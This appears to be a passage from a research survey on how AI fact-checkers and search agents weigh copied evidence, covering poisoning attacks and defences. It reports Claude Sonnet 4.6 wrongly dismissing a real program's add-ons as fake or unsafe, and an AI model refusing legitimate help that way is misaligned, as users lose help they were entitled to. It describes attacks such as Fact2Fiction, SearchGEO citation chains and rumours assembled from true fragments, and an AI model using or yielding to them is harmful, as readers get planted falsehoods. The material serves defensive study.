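The averages also understate the damage. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict on 23.6% of the claims when the only difference was four redundant paths. Qwen3-8B reported five independent studies when there was one, but its confidence fell, so the number of sources a model reports is a poor guide to how it uses them.

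Wang and colleagues then gave the models one study on each side of a claim, which should produce a verdict of "mixed", and added four redundant paths to the supporting side. This revealed effects that a test without opposing evidence would have missed. Qwen3-1.7B, which had seemed unaffected by copies, chose "supported" 69 points more often. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini kept their verdicts, but their confidence in the claim rose by about 5 points, whereas copies had lowered it when nothing contradicted the claim.

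Copies can also use up an agent's limited steps. When the agents had to explore the graph themselves in at most six steps, the share of steps spent on evidence they had already seen rose by 6 to 39 points after the redundant paths were added. GPT-5-mini then reached fewer of the distinct studies, and its accuracy fell by 62 points.

### A complete test in five versions

A fuller test for web verifiers would add paraphrases and a citation loop to these comparisons. Suppose a tester invents 200 claims like the footbridge story, so that no model can know the answers. The tester tells the verifier that half of such claims are true, that a writer who investigates one gets it right 65% of the time, and that people who repeat a story don't check it. The verifier has to work out from the pages who investigated and who copied.

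| Version | The five pages | Right confidence | Right confidence with one independent page against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | One writer's report and four pages about other bridges | 65% | 50% |
| Five copies | The same report, word for word, on five sites | 65% | 50% |
| Five paraphrases | The report and four rewrites, all with the same misspelling of the engineer's name | 65% | 50% |
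| Citation loop | An encyclopedia entry with no source, a later newspaper article that repeats it, two sites that cite the newspaper, and the revised entry, which now cites the newspaper too | 65% | 50% |
| Five independent sources | Reports by five writers, each based on a different record | 96% | 92% |

The four pages about other bridges keep the amount of text the same in every version. Without clues such as the misspelling and the dates, no verifier could tell the versions apart. The right answer for the loop is 65% because its first entry still counts as one person's report. It would be 50% if the instructions stated that somebody had planted that entry regardless of whether it was true.

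The tester should rotate the outlets' names between versions, so that no version gets the more reputable ones. In half of the sets, the pages should deny the claim instead, which makes the right answers 35% and 4%. Otherwise a verifier could do well just by leaning towards "true".

Scoring needs some care. Here are the answers four simple verifiers would give when nothing opposes the claim, with each verifier's average distance from the right answer, in points.

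| Verifier | Single | Copies | Paraphrases | Loop | Independent | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every page | 65% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 18 |
| Removes identical text | 65% | 65% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 12 |
| Ignores all repetition | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 6 |
| Traces origins | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 96% | 0 |

The average error makes the verifier that ignores all repetition look good, because 65% is the right answer in four of the five versions. Comparing its answers between versions is fairer. A verifier's answer should not change between the single source and any of the copied versions, and it should rise by 31 points between five copies and five independent sources. For a single score, the tester can count the claims for which all five answers are within 5 points of the right ones. Only the verifier that traces origins would score above zero.

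With 200 claims, the test can detect small effects. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 15 points across the claims, the tester can estimate the average difference to within about 2 points.

### Planting the evidence

Matched tests measure how a verifier weighs copies, but not what an attacker could gain from that weighting. Researchers measure the gain with evidence poisoning. They plant false documents where a verifier will retrieve them and count how often the result changes.

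*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two fact-checking systems, DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into smaller questions and look for evidence on each. It also tested them on a simple system that searches for the whole claim at once, for comparison. The claims were real, and professional fact-checkers had already judged them. Each came with a collection of web documents, about 823 on average. The researchers kept only the claims that a system had judged correctly before the attack. They then added false passages equal in number to 1% to 8% of the documents, or roughly 8 to 66 per claim.

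An earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, aims its passages at the whole claim, while Fact2Fiction aims them at the smaller questions and at the reasons the fact-checker gave in its original explanation. The table shows how often each attack changed a verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

| System | False passages added | PoisonedRAG | Fact2Fiction | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 8.9 |
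| DEFAME | 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 21.2 |
| InFact | 1% | 35.8% | 46.0% | 10.2 |
| InFact | 8% | 45.3% | 59.9% | 14.6 |
| Simple system | 1% | 42.4% | 43.4% | 1.0 |
| Simple system | 8% | 57.4% | 65.7% | 8.3 |

He, Li and colleagues report that Fact2Fiction's success rate was 8.9% to 21.2% higher than PoisonedRAG's. These figures are percentage points and apply only to attacks on DEFAME and InFact. In relative terms, Fact2Fiction succeeded about 26% to 50% more often against those two systems.

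With 8% false passages, Fact2Fiction, which targets the questions that DEFAME and InFact split a claim into, succeeded about as often against them as against the simple system. Splitting claims therefore seemed to protect them from the older attack largely because that attack did not target the questions.

The explanations that let readers check a fact-checker's verdict also helped the attack, because they showed which evidence to counter. When He, Li and colleagues spread the false passages evenly over the questions instead of concentrating them on the points emphasized in the explanation, the attack's success rate against InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6% at the lowest dose.

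The crudest attack, which planted copies of the false claim as evidence for it, worked much less well. It reversed about 18% of DEFAME's verdicts whether the dose was 1% or 8%. The systems read only five passages per search, so most of the extra copies probably went unread. Fact2Fiction's passages covered different points, and at the highest dose they made up 95% of what DEFAME retrieved.

### Several voices from one attacker

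*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted pages work better when they seem to come from different people. The researchers gave 13 models 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which password manager to use. Their test system, SearchGEO, replaced one or three of the ten search results with pages promoting an invented product or service. The other results were real, and the researchers published nothing on the open web. An attack succeeded if the model recommended the invented product or service.

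The table shows success rates for three kinds of attack. The first uses a single page that imitates an expert or institution. The second uses three pages of different types, such as a review and a news story, that make the same claim without mentioning each other. The third uses a citation chain, in which a review cites a fake authority and a forum post cites both.

| Model | Fake authority | Three agreeing pages | Citation chain |
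|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23% | 34% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 52% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 73% | 66% |
| Average of all 13 models | 14% | 25% | 37% |

The citation chain was the most successful on average, and for Kimi K2.6 it was the only one of the three that worked often. The citations in a chain add no new evidence about the product. But the chain also includes a fake authority, which the three agreeing pages lack, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the citations.

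A follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash was closer to a matched test. Showing the same fake authority once, twice or three times made almost no difference. With one, two and three differently written pages, the attack's success rate rose from 39% to 55% to 77%. The pages' position in the results had no significant effect. Gemini 3 Flash therefore discounted obvious repetition but treated one attacker's pages as several sources, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had done with reworded reports.

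Attackers can mislead a model with pages that contain only true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an attack that arranges true fragments to suggest a rumour that none of them establishes. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. A verifier that checked each fragment separately would have found nothing wrong.

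### News rewritten until it passes

Tests that use old claims can make a verifier look better than it is. In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2025) found that GPT-4o judged older claims from the fact-checking site Snopes almost perfectly without looking anything up, probably because they were in its training data. It did worse on recent claims, but its performance recovered with a Google search. Such a search can return the published fact-check, in which case the model can copy the verdict without weighing any evidence.

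One adversarial test started with 431 true NBC News stories from March 2024, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o rewrote each story to include believable errors. A second instance of GPT-4o, acting as a detector, compared the result with related news articles, scored its plausibility and listed what seemed wrong. The rewriter used those objections to revise the story, and the cycle ran for six rounds.

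The table shows how often the detector scored a random true story above a random fake one (50% is a coin toss).

| What the detector could consult | Fakes from the first round | Fakes from the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 48.8% |
| An archive of news articles | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Google | 93.1% | 86.1% |

The detector's performance fell most when it used the news archive, which it had also used during the rewriting. Its performance fell less when it used Google instead. The rewriting also made the fakes harder to detect for the Gemini and Llama models that Chen, Huang and Dhingra tested. People with access to Google judged 99 of 100 stories correctly, so the evidence needed to catch the fakes was available.

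One story was about low turnout in Iran's first parliamentary election since the 2022 protests over mandatory hijab laws. The rewriter first moved the election to Saudi Arabia, and the detector gave this version 2.1 out of 10 because Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. By the fifth round, the rewriter had moved the election back to Iran but changed the cause of the protests to local council policies and a building collapse. The detector gave this version 9.2, even though its output included a comment that no other source mentioned this cause.

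The detector registered that the other articles didn't mention the cause but gave this almost no weight. The omission was good evidence, as it was for the 96 sites that dropped the footbridge story, because reporters who covered the protests would have mentioned the cause.

### What a success rate leaves out

An attack success rate usually counts one outcome, such as a reversed verdict or a recommendation, so it can miss other serious damage. With 1% false passages, Fact2Fiction reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts but made 55.8% wrong in total, because some changed to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" instead. SearchGEO also measured how far each answer moved towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 15% of the citation-chain attacks counted as failures, the answer had moved by at least 0.3.

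Most success rates also don't account for confidence. Accepting a planted claim at 55% confidence counts the same as accepting it at 98%, although a reader is much more likely to act on the second answer. The experiment with true fragments separately counts cases where a model was at least 80% confident before it accepted the rumour, and other attack studies could easily do the same. A model's own assessment may not reveal a successful attack. When attacks on consumer technology questions succeeded, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average, while an outside model that didn't know about the attack rated them at 0.30.

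A verifier can get a perfect score on an adversarial test by rejecting everything unfamiliar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main SearchGEO test, sometimes by pointing out that the planted pages might be coordinated. Chen, Ren and colleagues then asked it to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program, using untampered search results. It gave no useful answer in any of the 10 cases, and in 8 it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 10 well, but when the experimenters planted pages, it recommended an invented add-on in all 10 cases.

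Claude made no such mistake in small checks with other software, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw. But ranking models by success rate alone would have put Claude first and hidden the mistake. An attack test needs a control in which several truly independent sources support something unfamiliar, just as GraphEcho needed its independent-source effect. SearchGEO's main comparison lacks this control because it only leaves out the planted pages.

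Resistance can also come from what a model already knows rather than from how it weighs evidence. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per case on average, and Chen, Ren and colleagues suggest that GPT models relied mostly on prior knowledge. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes a test on an artificial web where models can't answer from their training data. One false article at the top of the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it had unlimited access to truthful pages. The two tests aren't directly comparable because their models and tasks differ, but a verifier that does well on questions about familiar products may do badly on the footbridge.

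Rates from different tests are therefore hard to compare. *SafeSearch* reports attack success rates of up to 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in one set-up, while SearchGEO's overall rates range from 0% to 31.4%. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) allows a better comparison by pairing a clean web with a poisoned one and keeping the question and the false claim fixed. It also examines whether an agent that has accepted a false claim recovers if it keeps searching.

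Few tests follow a claim after the attack ends, although the aardvark nickname spread for years after a single edit. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) tracks claims in a simulated web where one agent fabricates them and five honest agents search and publish. The fabricator then leaves, and the experimenters measure whether the false claims survive.

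Laboratory tests usually assume that the attacker's pages reach the verifier. SearchGEO, for example, places them in the search results every time. If a real attacker got pages into the results for one question in fifty, an attack that succeeds 31% of the time when its pages appear there would corrupt only about 0.6% of answers.

### Do planted stories work outside the laboratory?

The best-known field evidence concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that republishes pro-Kremlin claims. Gizmodo reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) describes an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots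 repeated the falsehoods in 34% of their answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real answer in the other 18%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, had warned a month earlier that the network seemed designed to influence AI models rather than attract human readers. According to the AI Incident Database, the project called this tactic "LLM grooming".

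Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed with that explanation. They put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. UTS (2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. Pulse-Z quotes the researchers as saying that most of those references debunked the content and came mainly in answers to questions the mainstream press had barely covered. On this view, chatbots cite Pravda because there is little credible material on a topic (a data void), not because somebody has manipulated them.

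All four of these chatbots were also among NewsGuard's ten, so the gap between 34% and 5% probably comes mostly from the questions. NewsGuard chose stories it knew the network had promoted, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but a poor way to estimate what an ordinary user would see. The reply used only 13 questions, and its researchers call it small-scale. Neither study compared answers to the same question with and without access to Pravda's pages, which would be necessary to show that Pravda caused an answer.

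The word "grooming" also covers two mechanisms. A chatbot may have learned Pravda's falsehoods in training, or it may find Pravda's articles when it searches. If training is responsible, the falsehoods should persist with search turned off. If search is responsible, they should mostly disappear once good articles on the subject exist. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, each chatbot decided whether to search, so the results can't distinguish the two mechanisms.

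Data voids and deliberate manipulation can easily occur together. Lawfare and Riddle both argue that propaganda does best where reliable information is scarce. A void can explain why a chatbot ended up on a Pravda page, but not why the page was there. A handful of pages filled the void on bixonimania, and a propaganda network can fill voids on thousands of topics at once.

In SearchGEO, repeated copies of a claim didn't make a model more willing to accept it, but those pages had a guaranteed place in the results. On the real web, an operator first has to get a page retrieved, which would explain why a network publishes so many similar articles. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a real network that promotes content to AI search tools, describes how publishing similar claims through many accounts raises the chance that at least one is found. Such a campaign may influence answers even if almost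 nobody reads the accounts.

Later audits found better results. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time. That figure includes non-answers, so the comparable March figure is 52%, not 34%. If the questions were equally hard, the failure rate halved in two months.

In July 2026, NewsGuard and the broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 30 questions about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, counting partly right answers as failures. They let a false story pass unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often. Google objected that the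 questions were rare and not typical of normal use. That is a fair point about the overall rate, but not about how the products handle such questions when people ask them.

NewsGuard had already published fact-checks of the stories in its audits or prepared them for the test, which may have helped the chatbots. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. His work also suggests that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

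Some answers show whether a chatbot looked for a claim's origin. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine never reported it, and the claim came from a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI waited until the sixth paragraph to warn that it had found no official confirmation.

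Another question concerned a petition that supposedly called for the removal of Taiwan's president. NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false figure of eight million signatures, citing a website in a network of 13 fake news sites. When NPR tested ChatGPT, it responded that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited petition data.

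## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Grouping pages by origin has the best test results of the defences. Software gives the language model one record per group. But no known method can reliably identify which pages share an origin on the open web. Most published tests skip this step by giving the system the correct origins.

### Inferring who copied

*Integrating conflicting data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) treats shared errors on websites as evidence of copying, as a teacher might with pupils' answers. If two pupils give the same odd wrong date for a battle, one probably copied from the other, whereas two who give the right date may both have studied.

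Suppose two websites list the opening years of bridges. Each gets 20% of them wrong, and every bridge has ten equally likely wrong years. If one site copies, it takes 80% of its entries from the other and researches the rest.

| The two sites give | Chance if they work independently | Chance if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right year | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
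| The same wrong year | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Different years | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared error is therefore about as strong evidence of copying as twenty shared truths. Suppose the chance of copying starts at 10%. If two sites give the same correct year for all ten bridges, the chance rises to 41%. If they share seven correct years and two wrong ones but differ on the tenth bridge, it rises to 99%, even though they agree on fewer bridges.

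This requires knowing which years are wrong, which is usually what the user wants to find out. Dong and co-authors instead estimate the true values from the sites' votes, use those estimates to look for copying, give suspected copies less weight, and repeat the vote until the estimates stop changing.

A database with hundreds of entries per site provides plenty of data for this method. A claim verifier with five pages about one footbridge has much less, and would have to compare incidental details such as a misspelled name. A shared error on a true-or-false claim is also weaker evidence of copying than a shared wrong year, because everyone who gets the claim wrong gives the same answer. With the same error rates, its likelihood ratio is only 4.2. Copying is also harder to detect if the copyist corrects the mistakes, because shared errors are the best evidence of it.

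In a companion paper the same year, Dong and colleagues also used the sites' update histories. A site that keeps changing its entries shortly after another site does is probably copying from it.

More recent systems compare whole texts, with conflicting results. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang tested three ways of grouping short product write-ups. Matching identical text and matching shared runs of words both missed every group of reworded copies. A program that compares sentence meanings grouped all 192 sets correctly. But the similar program that Bara tested responded to the wording of the reports and hardly at all to their origin, and no other setting solved the problem.

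The test materials probably explain the difference. Liu, Zhou and Wang's copies all restated the same three facts, while their independent write-ups covered different ones, such as laboratory results and service records, so similar meaning was a good sign of a shared origin. Bara replaced each explanation with stock text that left out the report's own content, so the program could use only style. Neither test included the case that matters most to a verifier, in which independent investigators reach the same conclusion and write much the same thing.

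### Grouping pages before the model reads them

Once the groups are known, the software only has to remove exact copies within each group, join the passages that differ, and pass them to the model as one record. If the estate agent's page adds a detail about the footbridge, the model still receives it, but the page no longer looks like a separate source.

Liu, Zhou and Wang measured the effect of wrong groupings. They gave four small open-weight models 160 words of evidence for one side of a question, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words each. The words and their order stayed the same. In one comparison, all the words came from one document, so presenting them as four records was a false split. In the other, they came from four separate sources, so presenting them as a single record was a false merge.

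The table shows how many percentage points each error moved the probability of the answer that the evidence favoured, on 138 questions with web evidence.

| Model | One document shown as four records | Four sources shown as one record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +25 | −25 |
| Qwen3-4B | +24 | −32 |
| Phi-4-mini | +10 | −10 |
| Mistral-7B | +25 | −27 |

The two errors have effects of similar size, so the models seem to respond largely to the number of records, whatever their origin. The way evidence is divided into records therefore partly determines how much weight the models give it. A search tool that splits one long article into four passages can create false support even if nobody has copied anything.

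Some of the effect came from the formatting, because four records also have more labels and take up more space. When Liu, Zhou and Wang kept the number of records, the labels and the length the same and only moved words between slots, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points. All 16 effects were still in the expected direction, 12 of them clearly.

Grouping in software is also more dependable than asking the model to do it. Showing one page four times instead of once shifted the four models' choices by 9 to 49 points. Labelling the copies and telling the model to count each source once reversed at most 11 points of this shift, and sometimes slightly increased it. Removing the copies beforehand eliminated the shift because it restored the original prompt exactly.

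But software can control only what the model receives. In a test with invented products, four write-ups based on one marketing brief influenced three of the models more as separate records than as a single record, but influenced Mistral-7B less. With four independent write-ups, Qwen3-8B favoured separate records by 41 points in one order and a single record by 50 points in the reverse order. Operators therefore have to test grouping on the model they will use.

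Wang and colleagues tested grouping on agents that explore a graph of linked notes. Merging the paths that led to the same study before the agent started raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 42.5% to 83.3% on invented claims, but lowered it by about 17 points on real scientific claims. The reason for the drop is unclear, because each real claim had only one source document, so the agent can't have lost any real corroboration. GPT-5-mini did slightly better on real claims with grouping than without it (88.3% against 84.6%), so the drop may be specific to the smaller model.

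### Discounting instead of merging

Merging treats all the pages in a group as one source, which is too harsh if some of them did their own checking. A discount is more flexible. According to Bara, Wu (2026) puts sources with a common origin in a block and multiplies the weight of each by

1 / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

where m is the number of sources in the block and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The block as a whole then counts as its effective number of sources, and separate blocks add up.

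Suppose a verifier has four papers from one clinical trial and one paper from another. If the errors of the four have a correlation of 0.8, each gets a weight of 0.29 and together they count as 1.18 papers. Adding the paper from the other trial brings the total to 2.18, compared with 5 for a verifier that counts every paper and 2 for one that merges papers by trial.

The formula has the same limits as the effective number of sources, and it still requires a value for ρ. Bara estimated the correlations in his experiment from 100 separate cases with known answers, which is practical for a company that runs one model on one kind of document. This is much harder for a verifier that accepts any claim and any website, because the correlation between two newspapers depends on the story.

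*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to measure dependence directly when the sources are AI agents in a discussion. An operator intervenes in the discussion and sees which votes change. Those votes count as derivative and get less weight, which gives an effective number of votes for the consensus. For instance, if three of five agents switch sides when the operator removes the first agent's message, their agreement came mostly from that message. The method requires extra runs of the discussion, and it can't test a newspaper's decision to print a story, because nobody can rerun that decision.

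### Tracing claims to their roots

Instead of inferring origins from the texts, a system could follow each claim back to where it started. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), from a research nonprofit, proposes a public system that would do this for any claim a reader comes across. The steps are roughly these:

1. Break each document into single claims, and mark whether each is new or taken from elsewhere, and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.
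2. Follow the citations back to build a tree of sources, and estimate the likely links where a writer cites nothing.
3. Score the reliability of the claim from the sources at each level, looking for circular citations, groups that cite each other to gain standing, and conflicts of interest.
4. Store the results in a public database where people can endorse or dispute each link.

Other software could read a claim's history and standing directly from this database. AI answers that gave no sources would count as weak sources, which would encourage developers to build systems whose answers people can check.

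A system can easily find a citation loop by following the links between sources, provided every link is recorded. In citogenesis, one link is missing because the newspaper takes its story from the encyclopedia without crediting it, and the encyclopedia then cites the newspaper. The system has to guess the missing link, for instance from the dates.

The editors who dealt with the Brazilian aardvark used a version that took much less work when they asked for a source from before 2008. A verifier could do the same by finding the earliest dated appearance of a claim and checking what that page was based on. This fails if the earliest page is gone or if a site shows a false date.

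Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but admits that errors could build up when a model's output feeds into further steps. If a model traces each link correctly 95% of the time, it gets a five-link chain entirely right 77% of the time and a ten-link chain 60%.

Forethought also expects cost to be a problem if the system tries to cover everything. It doesn't estimate the cost of tracing, but it estimates that a related tool for flagging misleading sentences would cost at least $1 per hour of reading, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Tracing could easily need more work per claim. If a claim leads to five pages, each of those to five more, and each of those to another five, the system has to read 155 pages. A shared database would divide the cost among many readers, but it would also pass any mistake on to them, as a verifier does when it reuses old verdicts.

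The proposal is a design sketch, and Forethought reports no tests of it. Forethought also says the system makes most sense at a large scale, which makes it hard to start. A verifier for one field, such as medicine, could begin with existing records like trial registration numbers.

### Keeping a claim's status attached

Tracing is easier if a system never loses the information. The memory experiments showed that models can mostly record who said something and how sure they were when prompted to. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* suggests going further when agents pass summaries to each other. Each summary could list the evidence behind a conclusion separately from any connections an agent added itself.

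Acceptance of the rumour built from true fragments still stayed above 50% when that study's agents voted on it, or when a judge who could see the original material reviewed their reports. A reviewer who can check the originals may not notice which step was a guess. With a record of the added connections, the judge would at least know where to look.

The same record would help with corrections. If it lists what each conclusion depends on, software can find every conclusion to recheck after someone withdraws a source, as the CIA did with its reports on Niger.

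Labels on tools would address semantic laundering, in which a tool call returns a model's guess as if it were an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar's three classes of tool are a start, but a verifier needs labels that specify more exactly what each output can establish. For the footbridge, the labels might look like this.

| Tool | What its output establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Five pages contain the claim today | Whether any of the writers checked it |
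| Citation lookup | The cited article exists | Whether the article is right, or where its story came from |
| Memory search | The system saved this claim last week | What the saved note was based on |
| Second language model | Another model accepts the claim | How often the two models make the same mistake |
| County records | The building file describes welded joints | Whether the file is accurate, and whether an older welded bridge exists |

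*Stop asking large language models to verify large language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a similar division of labour, in which ordinary software should settle questions that have fixed rules and models should handle only those that need judgement. The software's checks give the same result every time, but they establish only narrow facts about the chain of evidence, not whether the claim is true.

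The software that runs the tools has to assign the labels, because if the model reads them from the text, an attacker can fake one by writing "official record" on a web page. Labels can also be applied too strictly. A system that bars every generated statement from its evidence loses a second model's useful opinion. Romanchuk and Bondar didn't test the remedy, so it is unknown how much tool labels improve verdicts. They are easy to add, though, because the software already knows which tool it called.

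### Training models to use provenance

A record of origins helps only if the model uses it, and models that can identify a shared origin often don't take it into account. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to take shared origins into account.

The training cases are invented yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valve is open. Each comes with a starting probability, each source's record of right and wrong measurements, and reports that state which earlier report they repeat. The correct probability can therefore be calculated. Every case has several versions, and the training rewards three relations between them:

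- Adding reports that only repeat earlier ones should leave the model's answer unchanged.
- Adding a new observation should change the answer by the same amount, however many repetitions came before it.
- The order of two new observations shouldn't matter.

Huang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, which taught the same models the right probabilities without the extra relations. They then passed a report along eight times, each new report quoting the model's previous answer. The table gives changes and errors in log-odds, where an increase of 1 raises a claim's probability from 50% to 73%.

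| Measure | Qwen3-4B, ordinary | Qwen3-4B, provenance | Phi-4-mini, ordinary | Phi-4-mini, provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after eight repetitions (should be 0) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error in the response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

A model could get the first row right by ignoring every report after the first. To rule this out, the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and result, where one repeated an old measurement and the other gave a new one. After ordinary training, Qwen3-4B distinguished between the two reports by only about 3% of the correct amount. After provenance training, this rose to 78%. The figures for Phi-4-mini were 7% and 77%.

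These are large gains, but an error of 0.40 still means answering 60% when the right answer is 50%. Provenance training used 13 versions of each case, whereas ordinary training used 7, so some of the improvement may come from seeing more examples. When tested with values for the starting probabilities and the sources' records that were not in the training, models with provenance training gave less accurate probabilities than models with ordinary training, although their response to new evidence still improved.

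Huang and colleagues also assume that the stated origins are correct. A model that has learned to rely on such statements may be easier to mislead with false ones, but they didn't test this.

Wang and colleagues trained their graph agent by trial and error. It gained points for correct verdicts, for counting sources correctly and for finding new ones, and lost points for revisiting evidence. On invented claims, accuracy rose by 41.5 points and the share of repeat visits fell by 37 points. But the agent had partly learned to stop early. When six separate sources were available, it reached about a third of them, while the untrained agent reached more than four fifths.

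An agent may stop searching too early because it can't tell what it has missed. If it finds one study for the claim and one against, the evidence looks evenly balanced. That verdict is right if those are the only two studies, but wrong if four more support the claim. On real scientific claims, the trained agent was 3.6 points less accurate than the untrained one.

The training also did little to improve how the model weighed evidence. When the model received all the paths at once, five paths from one study raised its confidence by 7.4 points, compared with 7.5 before training. On the invented claims, merging the paths came within four points of the trained agent's accuracy and needed no training. Merging is therefore the better first choice when the origins are already known, provided that it doesn't hurt the model's performance on real claims, as it did with Qwen3-4B.

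### When origins stay hidden

These defences all work better the more a verifier knows about the origins of reports, but some people have reasons to hide those origins. If verifiers give independent sources more weight, a copyist gains by not naming the original. Someone planting a false claim can also invent five separate investigations, complete with names and dates. Even a perfect record of where each report came from would then show five false origins.

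Secrecy is sometimes legitimate, as when a journalist wants to show that two reports come from different informants without naming them. Bara suggests cryptography could help, because a person can commit to a list of sources and then prove that it doesn't overlap with another list while keeping both secret. He leaves the design of such a system to future work.

Separate original sources don't guarantee independence either. Two surveys may draw on the same unusual group of people, and two sensors may suffer from the same interference. A language model that rewrites a report can also add something from its training data, and a list of fetched documents won't show that.

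False variety is also easy to produce. Bara cites work by Lee and Kim (2026) in which differently worded passages created apparent corroboration and got past filters for near-duplicates. An attacker might also use grouping to weaken honest sources. Many grouping programs put two pages together if a chain of similar pages connects them, so a page that borrows from two independent reports could cause the program to merge those reports. Liu, Zhou and Wang's results suggest that this could remove much of the reports' influence.

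Engineers use a cautious method called covariance intersection to combine measurements when they don't know how dependent those measurements are. The precision it gives is never higher than the measurements would justify under the worst possible correlation. For a single quantity, such as the length of the footbridge, the result is only as precise as the best single measurement. Five surveyors who worked independently would therefore count as one, which discards a lot of useful information if copying is rare.

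Discounting can even reverse a correct verdict. Suppose three engineers, each right 70% of the time, separately inspect the footbridge and report that its joints are welded. Their reports look alike because they fill in the same standard form. A historian who is right 80% of the time says that the joints are riveted. If the claim starts at even odds, the four reports together make it 76% likely that the joints are welded. A verifier that mistakes the engineers' reports for copies counts them as one and puts the probability at 37%, so it rejects the claim.

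A verifier can avoid some of this damage by assigning a probability to copying instead of deciding whether it happened. If there was a 10% chance from the start that the engineers' reports all came from one inspection, the verifier should have 64% confidence in the engineers' claim, and if the chance was 30%, it should have 51%. It should side with the historian only if the chance was above about 32%.
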